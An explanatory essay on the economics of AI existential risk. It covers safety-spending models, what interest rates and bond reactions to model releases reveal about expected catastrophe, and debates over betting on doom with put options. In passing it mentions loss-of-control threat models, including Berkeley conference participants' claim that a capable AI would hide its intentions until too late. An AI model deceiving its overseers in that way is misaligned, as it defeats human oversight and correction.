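Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which threatened Americans with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost roughly 4 percent of its GDP by acting to limit the deaths. Many experts think the mortality risk from AI is at least as large.

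Jones accepts that the comparison is only suggestive. The pandemic was short, nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount, and people who stayed at home could see what they were avoiding. His main argument uses the value of life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). If the danger lies ten or twenty years ahead, people could cover this amount by spending 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year until then, and they would do so even if they cared only about themselves.

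In Jones's central case, the chance of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Devoting one full year's GDP to safety would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the total risk to 0.67 percent.

| What changes from the central case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
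|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

(Spending falls when it works very well because less of it is enough.)

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The average best spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent. These shares describe the ranges he chose and are not the odds that the spending is worthwhile. By his approximation, spending nothing is best when

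*k* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *k* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the central case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is a tenth as large, or spending works only a fifth as well, it falls below 1.

The most important assumption is therefore that spending on safety reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile, and nobody has measured how much it does. One percent of American GDP is about $850 per person a year. The first few dollars would plausibly pay for useful research, but it is much less clear that the field could make good use of the last few hundred.

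In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed why markets and governments underinvest in preventing extinction, pointing out that much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries. Jones's calculation suggests that the benefit to people alive today may already be enough to justify investing in prevention.

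### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In his model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control.

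In Gan's model, a regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard from exceeding about 5 percent without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. Without any safety research, the final AI model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If the AI companies devote all their computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17, which is within the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

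One policy that comes close to this limit is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so developing AI at the original pace uses an eighth of the computing power instead of half, and the companies can put the rest into safety. This works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

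A pause without enough safety research can make things worse, because the existing AI stays dangerous during the pause. On Gan's full-speed path, with the usual amount of safety research, pausing for an extra month reduces total risk at the start but increases it after about month 16. By then the current model is very dangerous and there is little development left to protect. Jones's model treats the risk as a one-off, so it leaves out this effect of timing.

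Gan's conclusion depends on how productive safety research is. He infers this from the forecasters' judgment that careful regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a one-year pause. In his main case, he also assumes that lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, learning first is justified only if research is more productive than he assumes. AI companies could test whether it carries over by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

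### Whether this answers Cowen

Cowen asked for explicit assumptions, equations and peer review, and this literature now has all of them. Jones's first paper and Acemoglu and Lensman's both appeared in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading refereed journal. Growiec and Prettner thank an editor and two anonymous reviewers in the April 2026 version of their paper, so it reached referees after seven rejections without review. Benzell (2024) reviewed Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Existential Risk and Growth"* for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of working papers.

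Cowen knew of some of this work before he said there was none. In September 2019, a post on his blog, *Existential risk and growth*, reproduced the abstract for Aschenbrenner's first model. The abstract lists "powerful artificial intelligence run amok" among the possible catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later thanked Cowen for comments. In December 2025, he posted the abstract of their new version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) and called it "self-recommending".

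He could still say that none of these papers is the model he asked for, since he wanted to know how the world is supposed to end. Jones made up his hazard rates, Gan took his from forecasters, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose theirs to match a figure in Stern's climate review. In each case the probability of catastrophe is an assumption rather than a result, and peer review can't change that.

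Growiec and Prettner come closest to calculating it. They multiply out the chances that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes control (*p*₂), and that it is misaligned (*p*₃), then add the case in which its goals are good at first but later go wrong and nobody can correct them (*p*₄):

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each is 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. But they call their inputs rough guesses and decline to make predictions from them. Like Carlsmith's multiplication, the formula organises people's judgments but still depends on them.

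The models also include little about what life would be like for the people who survive. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) objects that an objective made up of consumption, utility or survival leaves out things like health, relationships and control over one's own life. This matters because an existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive. For example, Jones's planner would count a comfortable life under a permanent AI dictatorship as a success.

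The best reply to Cowen is that people can often choose a policy without agreeing on p(doom), because they only need to know whether it is above or below a threshold. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the threshold for adopting AI is 4.9 percent if life expectancy stays the same and 29 percent if it doubles. Two people who put the risk at 10 and 20 percent should both reject AI in the first case and both adopt it in the second, so they would do better to debate how much AI will extend lives than to debate p(doom).

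The threshold for spending on safety is far lower. With the other numbers in Jones's central case unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the risk over the next decade exceeds roughly 0.3 percent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 20 percent should both want to spend on safety, although they would disagree about how much.

This reply has limits. Gan reran his scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the permitted monthly hazard in step with the risk, and found that safety research needed to be just as productive as before. The result seems independent of p(doom) because he changed the limit along with the risk. If the regulator keeps the original limit and the full-speed risk is 10 percent, the minimum learning time falls from 17 months to about 6, so people who disagree about the risk would also disagree about how much delay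 they need.

The thresholds for adopting AI are also useful only to someone who can refuse it. Jones sets aside the question of how anyone would shut AI down, while Cowen's case for going ahead rests on the claim that nobody can. The argument for a safety budget does not depend on whether AI can be shut down. Cowen already supports work on alignment, and he could accept Jones's case for spending much more on it without agreeing to a pause or naming a p(doom).

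## What long-term interest rates say about expected AI catastrophe

Jones, Gan and the other growth economists had to assume a probability of catastrophe. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested looking for one in long-term real interest rates, which are set by markets. They argued in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that these rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, ran an extract that month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023).

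The argument is that someone who expects to be dead in ten years has no use for savings then, and someone who expects to be fifty times richer hardly needs them. Both would rather spend their money now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

### The formula

Suppose a person consumes *c* this year and expects to consume *c*(1 + *g*) next year. An extra dollar spent now is worth *c*^(−γ). If they lend the dollar instead, they get back 1 + *r* dollars next year, each worth (*c*(1 + *g*))^(−γ). They divide this by 1 + ρ because they are impatient, and multiply it by 1 − δ, the chance that they are alive to collect. If spending and lending are equally attractive,

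*c*^(−γ) = (1 + *r*) × (1 − δ) / (1 + ρ) × (*c*(1 + *g*))^(−γ)

Solving for the interest rate gives

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ / (1 − δ)

and when all the rates are small, this is close to

*r* ≈ ρ + δ + γ*g*

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, and usually fold δ into ρ. With time preference of 1 percent, it gives these real interest rates:

| | Growth *g* | Extinction hazard δ | *r* if γ = 1 | *r* if γ = 2 |
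|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% | 61% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 10% | 13% | 15% |

(The approximation is too low when the rates are large. For a 10 percent hazard with γ = 1, the exact equation gives 14.5 percent.)

These are one-year rates, and a 30-year rate is roughly the average of thirty of them. If everybody knew that explosive growth would start in twenty years, the 30-year rate with γ = 1 would already be about 12 percent.

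Nobody knows that, of course, so the rate has to reflect a probability. A bond is worth nothing to a buyer who will be extinct when it matures, and not much to one who will be vastly richer. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 14 times richer, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth only 7 percent as much to them as it is today. As a simplification, suppose buyers think there is a probability *p* that AI will make the repayment worthless to them, in one way or the other, before a bond matures in *T* years. They will then pay only 1 − *p* of its usual price, which raises the yearly interest rate by

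−log(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance that AI makes the repayment worthless | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Chow and colleagues got similar results from a fuller model. They used Cotra's forecasts, which put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2 percent until 2030 and 4 percent by the late 2030s. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would cause extinction, and growth of 30 percent a year if it did not. With these numbers, the 30-year real rate should have been 5.9 percent, which is 3.1 points higher than the 2.8 percent without AI. The simplified formula gives a rise of 3.3 points when it uses the 63 percent chance of transformative AI within thirty years that the forecasts add up to.

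The second table also shows that a moderate p(doom) would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate. That rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were much more plausible causes than AI. Their method is better at testing confident forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon. If investors had put the chance of transformative AI by 2032 at 50 percent, and assumed the same yearly chance after that, the 30-year rate would have been 6.5 points higher.

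A risk proponent who expects AI to either kill everyone or bring abundance should use the total chance of transformative AI in the formula, not p(doom). Interest rates therefore provide evidence mainly about whether and when someone will build very capable AI, which is the first premise of the argument for catastrophe. They provide hardly any evidence about whether that AI would be misaligned.

### What the rates were

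Most bonds pay a fixed sum, so their interest rate includes the inflation investors expect. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and their yields are close to real interest rates. Chow and colleagues relied mainly on these inflation-linked bonds.

The American 30-year real interest rate was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7 percent over the year, and ended it at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent, so buyers accepted that £100 would shrink to the buying power of about £30 by the time the bond matured. Real rates in the data had never risen above 5 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years, and did not think it especially likely within thirty or fifty either.

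This conclusion depends on real rates moving with expected growth, which many economists had doubted because earlier studies found little or no link. Chow and colleagues plotted real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following ten to twenty years, and found that higher rates tended to come before higher growth. Their fitted line predicted growth of 2.6 percent a year from an American 10-year rate of 1.6 percent. They warned against taking the line too seriously, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow at the same time.

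A draft academic version followed in November. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When forecasters expected yearly growth over the next decade to be one percentage point higher, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. The difference was only about 0.2 points when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They trusted changes over time more than levels. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

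If that relationship held for a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth, real rates would rise by about 15 percentage points. But it was estimated from very small changes in expected growth, and the economists had removed any change of more than half a point between two surveys. Expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The data support the direction of the effect but show that other things usually matter more. In the draft, the economists had not yet finished a further test, which used patent announcements to try to show that expected growth causes the higher rates.

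Economists can't run a similar test for extinction because there is no reliable record of how its probability has changed. The draft instead cites evidence from people who learned about their own chances of dying. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, as fewer women died in childbirth after 1946, each added year of life expectancy raised time in education by 3 percent.

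These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Expecting extinction could have a stronger effect, because a person with a fatal disease may still save for their children. The evidence on nuclear war is mixed. The forum post reported that people who feared a nuclear war saved less, while the draft mostly reports that they saved more. Unlike extinction, nuclear war would leave survivors, and someone who expects to survive but be poor has good reason to save.

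### Either AI is far off or the market is wrong

Chow and colleagues offered two possible conclusions. One is that transformative AI is unlikely in the next few decades. This follows from the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on it. If interest rates were several points too low, investors would correct them, because they could make a fortune by doing so.

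They gave two examples of share prices that seemed to reflect information the public didn't have. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors singled out the company responsible before any official finding. In 1954, after the first announcements about the hydrogen bomb, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while the share prices of companies producing other candidate metals didn't change. The economist Armen Alchian correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium. In both cases some people already knew the answer and investors only had to pick out one company or metal, which is a different kind of problem from forecasting AI over thirty years.

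The other conclusion is that the market is wrong. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs $55 at a rate of 2 percent and $23 at 5 percent, so anyone who bets against such bonds before the rise makes a large profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of American government bonds by about $1 trillion. They advised people who expected AI soon to bet on higher rates, or to borrow cheaply and spend the money on something useful, such as AI safety research. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

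### Whether informed traders could correct the price

The most common objection is that nobody profits from being right about extinction. Suppose a fund is sure that a misaligned AI will suddenly kill everyone in 2035, and that nobody else will see it coming. If the fund bets on higher rates, it pays the costs of the bet for years, and rates don't move before everyone dies. Bets against shares, including put options, have the same problem. A bet on abundance can pay out, but it does so when an extra dollar matters least.

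Chow and colleagues accept that the trade fails in this scenario, but reply that the scenario requires both a very sudden takeoff and investors who notice nothing until the end. In a slower takeoff, rates would rise earlier and the fund could collect. They add that borrowing makes sense even if investors never recognize the risk. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year, and can borrow $10 at no interest, expects to repay $5 on average. That person should be happy to borrow at any rate below 100 percent.

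Taking out a large long-term loan is good advice for someone who expects extinction, but it does little to correct bond prices. Banks don't lend households large sums for thirty years at the government's rate, and too few people expect extinction for their mortgages to move the bond market. The original argument doesn't depend on clever traders if ordinary savers expect a catastrophe, because they will save less and rates will rise. If only a few informed people expect it, bond prices will reflect their view only if they can profit before it happens, and they can't if the catastrophe is sudden.

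Another critic compared savers to card players in a losing position, who should play as if the cards they need will come, because their choices matter only if that happens. On this view, people who fear extinction should keep saving for the futures in which they survive. But a person can enjoy a dollar spent today even if they die next year, while a saved dollar is useful only if they survive. The formula already weights the future in which they survive by its probability.

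### How many investors need to believe it

A commenter on the forum post thought the reasoning would mislead people who regard prices as slightly mystical. The commenter argued that prices combine the thoughts of traders, and that trading firms' internal messages would contain almost nothing about AI and interest rates in 2050. Others replied that the arguments about AI were public and that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had spent heavily on the theory that transformative AI was near. One person said that people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. Another answered that Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

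Chow and colleagues suggest treating a price, roughly, as an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will make a 30-year bond worthless to them, and everyone else puts the chance at zero. The weighted average is 5 percent, which raises the 30-year rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. A small group can move the price further only if its members bet much more than their share of the wealth and hold the bet until others agree, and they could easily run out of money or patience first.

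Alternatively, most investors may have considered the idea and rejected it. The low rate would then contain information, but only about what investors think of the same arguments everyone else has read.

The forum users tried to settle the matter with Covid-19. They had been discussing the virus since late January 2020, but American shares began to crash only on 20 February, which several users took as proof that markets had been slow. One of them later found that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries other than China each reported ten or more new cases, so perhaps investors had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. Either way, markets reacted at most a few weeks late, which would be soon enough to give some warning of a gradual AI takeover, but this doesn't show that investors can foresee one decades ahead.

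### When growth might not raise rates

The size of the effect depends heavily on γ, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5, according to the draft. Over that range, the formula gives a real rate of 16 to 151 percent at 30 percent growth, and 2 to 11 percent at ordinary growth of 2 percent. The upper end of the second range is far above observed rates, so the formula is a poor guide to the level of interest rates. But every value of γ in the range still implies a large rise in rates if investors expect explosive growth, and the extinction term does not contain γ.

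Another objection is that people may want to save more if they expect AI to take their jobs and make capital extremely productive, because they would want to own as much capital as possible when it arrives. But someone who expects capital to earn 30 percent a year from 2035 should not buy a bond that pays 2 percent until 2055. They would buy shares, or short-term bonds that they could exchange for shares later. The extra saving could therefore lower interest rates for the years before AI arrives, while long-term bonds would have to pay more to compete with capital afterwards.

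Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. In the formula, growth raises rates because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Phil Trammell has shown that this need not happen if growth consists of new goods. Someone who already owns everything available today may have little use for another dollar, but would value it highly if it could buy a cure for ageing. Chow and colleagues accept this exception in their draft. They also accept one for people who care only about keeping up with their neighbours, since an extra dollar remains just as useful to them when everyone gets richer together.

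Uncertainty matters as well. If growth varies around its average with variance *v*, and the variation follows the usual bell curve (in logarithms), the formula becomes

*r* ≈ ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²*v*

because people save as a precaution against bad years. With γ = 2 and a typical deviation of 2 points, this lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. With a typical deviation of 10 points, it lowers the rate by 2 points, which could hide a good deal of optimism about growth.

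Inequality may be the biggest problem with using interest rates to infer what markets expect from AI. Chow and colleagues argued that if only a few people became very rich, their reluctance to save would still determine the rate, because they would own most of the wealth. Caleb Maresca reached a different conclusion in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who determine the price of safe bonds miss out on these gains, and some lose labour income, so they want to save. Maresca therefore advises caution about treating bond yields as a signal of market expectations.

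All of these exceptions concern growth. In every model that Chow and colleagues reviewed, a higher risk of extinction raised the real rate. A low rate is therefore stronger evidence against expected extinction than against expected abundance. But an existential catastrophe could instead leave people alive, powerless and poor. If investors feared that outcome and expected their bonds to still pay, they would save more and rates would fall.

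If rates did rise, it would be hard to tell whether investors expected extinction or abundance. In Chow and colleagues' model, changing the probability of misalignment from zero to 100 percent raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Share prices may not separate the two outcomes either. Shares would be worthless after extinction, but Chow and colleagues explain in a separate post why they might not be worth a great deal in an age of abundance. A share's price depends on future profits divided by an interest rate, and transformative AI could raise the rate by more than the profits. The profits might also go to an unlisted company, or to a government that takes over the company.

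### What bonds do when a new model comes out

Interest rates depend on so many things that it may be easier to study how they change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for American government bonds. The first versions covered AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

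Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models, although the simple theory predicts that an impressive model should raise them. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so the drop wasn't only a change in expected inflation. It began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

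A drop of that size could easily be a coincidence, since bonds respond to all kinds of news. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and corrected for having tested many bonds. Random dates would produce such an extreme result about 4 percent of the time over a window of fifteen trading days on either side of the release, and 13 percent of the time over thirty days on either side. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave 8 and 15 percent for the same two windows.

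This evidence is suggestive but not strong. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, when releases came so close together that their windows overlap. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The general pattern holds when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one, two or three dates, but leaving out some pairs makes it statistically insignificant.

Their evidence is stronger when they split the releases by how predictions changed on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people predict when the first general AI will arrive. The median date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, and random dates would match that result less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

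### Why good news about AI might lower yields

By the formula, a fall of 0.1 points in *r* with γ = 2 means that investors expect yearly growth to be about 0.05 points lower, or that they have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money no longer matters) by 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi get almost the same figures from their own model. They also multiply their figures by 30, the number of releases, to get a fall of 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

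These totals are hard to believe. Investors could lower their estimate of the yearly chance by 2.9 points only if it had been at least that high, and a constant 2.9 percent a year implies a 59 percent chance over thirty years. Investors very probably did not expect that, since the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent in late 2022. Thirty drops of 0.1 points should also have lowered yields by about three points, but long-term real rates rose over the period. Either other forces more than offset the drops, or most of the drops faded after a few weeks.

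Andrews and Farboodi also showed that a lower perceived risk of extinction cannot be the full explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day both become worthless if humanity dies out before then, so a change in the chance of extinction alone would move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. Around the releases, the ratio changed for bonds of nine years or longer.

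People have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI. The results support a weaker claim, because investors may think AI matters for the economy or the government's budget without expecting anything on the scale of the industrial revolution.

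Several economists have since explained how *good* news about growth could lower yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes American government debt safer because it raises revenue by much more than it raises mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. By official estimates, productivity growth that was 0.1 points a year slower over a decade would cost the government $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The three economists calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. They admit that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

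Andrews and Farboodi tested this idea using the price of insurance against an American government default. If AI news made the debt safer, the insurance should have become cheaper around the releases, but it mostly didn't. They also discuss Ricardo Caballero's explanation, in which AI makes wealthy people wealthier and these people save much of what they gain, partly in bonds.

Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), divided the releases by whether anyone could download the model. Yields fell when companies released closed models and rose when they released open ones. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

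None of these accounts explains why yields fall on good news but do not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI.

If Maresca, Caballero or Lustig and his co-authors are right, a low interest rate does not show that investors expect little growth from AI. That removes much of the support for the 2023 argument about abundance. It does not affect the argument about extinction, since none of their explanations gives people who expect to die a reason to save.

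### Where rates stood in 2026

In a podcast interview on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent. That was the highest in at least twenty years and more than a percentage point above its level at the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, the simplified formula would imply that the chance of extinction or abundance within thirty years had risen by about 29 percentage points.

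Halperin attributed the rise in interest rates mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, not to AI. He thought AI was probably already pushing rates up in a more ordinary way, because technology companies were borrowing huge sums to build data centres. Meta alone had sold about $27 billion of bonds in a single deal. Such borrowing raises interest rates even if lenders expect nothing more than a good return.

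Other economists add to the list of causes. A presentation at Brookings (2025) considered what would happen to rates if military spending rose from 2.6 to 3.9 percent of GDP, partly funded by borrowing. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025) argue in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* that declines in inflation and default risk explain much of the long fall in yields, and that default risk may have returned since the pandemic. Some forces still push rates down. Brookings attributes the decline since the early 1980s partly to ageing populations, who save more for retirement, and to slow productivity growth.

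Any of these could hide the effect of a 10 or 20 percent chance of transformative AI, and Halperin doesn't claim to detect effects that small. He said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5 percent instead of 2 or 3. He concludes from them only that markets don't confidently expect 30 percent growth in the next twenty or thirty years, though he considers it quite possible in the longer run. The 10-year real rate may be a better indicator. It would rise by about seven percentage points if investors came to expect a 50 percent chance of extinction or abundance within a decade.

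## The challenge to bet on doom or short the market

Interest rates reflect, at best, what investors as a group expect. Cowen prefers to ask people who warn of AI doom what they have done with their own savings. He argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe should hold investments that gain when markets fall, and that hardly any of them do.

An investor can bet against a share by shorting it, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. A put option, which pays when an asset's price falls below an agreed level, is safer because the buyer can lose only the premium.

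In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen addressed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He admired how fast they learn other subjects but had never met one who understood finance as well. When he asked whether they had thought about shorting the market, he kept hearing answers he called "first-order wrong". He allowed that there might be better versions of these answers, but said people were using them to dismiss the question.

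He listed ten answers he had been given. People told him that they shouldn't have to gamble, that they didn't know how to short, and that they weren't buying shares anyway. They said that the stock market hadn't predicted Hitler, that they didn't know when the world would end, and that it would end too suddenly for anyone to cash in. They also said that they would have no use for money if the world ended and that things would be great if it didn't. The other two answers were that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had already made them a lot of money and that the shares looked likely to make them more.

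Cowen replied to the complaint that the trade is gambling by writing that, for someone with these views, it is hedging. He left readers to answer the other objections. He found it especially odd that none of the people who thought AI would soon be able to destroy humanity planned to ask an AI how to do the trade.

In an addendum he recommended repeatedly spending a small percentage of one's wealth on puts. By August 2026, in *Mistakes in financial economics*, he was suggesting $5,000 or $10,000 a year. His advice is to buy puts that are far "out of the money", meaning they pay only after a very large fall, and to keep the rest of the portfolio invested in the usual way. This is much milder than "short the market" sounds, since anyone who follows it still profits from a boom.

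### What the puts would pay for

Suppose an investor spends $5,000 every January on one-year puts that cover $500,000 of shares and pay for any fall beyond 30 percent. If the shares are down 60 percent when the puts expire, the investor receives 30 percent of $500,000, or $150,000.

| Future | Premiums paid | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe for ten years | $50,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
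| AI causes visible disasters, and shares fall 60% in the sixth year | $30,000 | $150,000 | +$120,000 |
| Shares triple, then everyone suddenly dies in the sixth year | $30,000 | $0 | −$30,000 |

The puts make money only if investors notice the disasters while there is still time to collect. A willingness to buy them therefore tests whether someone expects that kind of disaster, not whether they expect extinction.

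For these puts to pay, shares also have to fall quickly. If shares fall by 20 percent a year for five years, they lose two-thirds of their value, but none of the puts pays anything, because each January's strike price is set from the new, lower share price. Longer-lasting puts would help, but they cost more.

Then there is the question of whether the puts are worth their price. Ordinary crashes happen too, so they justify part of the premium. Say they justify $3,500, and the other $1,500 is what sellers charge for taking on the risk. To make up the difference, the buyer needs to see an extra 1 percent chance each year of an AI crash that pays $150,000. A p(doom) of 20 percent spread over twenty years, or about 1.1 percent a year, is just enough if every catastrophe starts with such a crash, and not enough if only half of them do. (People buy insurance at worse odds than this, because money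 is worth more to them after a disaster.)

So Cowen's advice is reasonable for people who think visible disasters are fairly likely, but poor for people who expect a boom and then sudden death.

### Replies and rejoinders

Some effective altruists examined the question and ended up less sure than Cowen. A hedge helps if takeoff is slow and share prices fall, which could well happen if several AI systems end up fighting over scarce chips and energy. But prices might also keep rising while life gets worse for people, if AIs run the companies and trade mostly with one another. The effective altruists also had trouble finding a suitable hedge to buy. Someone who expects disaster in the next four to twenty years may pay premiums for a very long time, and funds that bet on market turmoil tend to lose most of their value in the meantime. Cowen replies that paying a modest yearly premium requires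 no borrowing and no forecast of the date.

The objection he takes most seriously is that the end will come as a surprise. At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, many risk proponents told him that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was too late. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he pointed out that if markets won't fall even a little in advance, then neither events nor further thought will persuade any more investors. He asked why anyone should believe an argument now if twenty more years of evidence won't convert a single person.

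It's a good question, but it assumes that share prices fall when investors become more worried. The simplest formula for the price of a share is

price = *D* / (*r* + δ − *g*)

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors require, *g* is the growth of dividends and δ is the extinction hazard. With a dividend of $3, a required return of 5 percent and growth of 2 percent, the share is worth $100. If investors come to believe in a hazard of 1 percent a year, the price drops to $75, as Cowen would expect. But suppose the same arguments also convince them that AI will make profits grow one point faster. Then the price is $100 again, and the risk proponents have persuaded everybody without moving the market at all.

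The science journalist Tom Chivers objected that shorting the market is a terrible idea if AI produces an enormous boom, which is his median expectation, and pointless if AI kills everyone, which is the tail risk. Cowen quoted this in *Mistakes in financial economics* and replied that an investor can be long and also hold puts. He added that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great worry in which the puts would pay. Chivers's objection left out this period, and their underlying disagreement is about how likely it is, though neither gave a probability.

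In September 2026 Yglesias reported that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia. Others recommend call options on index funds, which pay if prices rise above an agreed level. Taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in its shares would also have worked out well. He argued that, for an investor, the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble. He also found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their forecast is so hard to tell apart from the optimists'.

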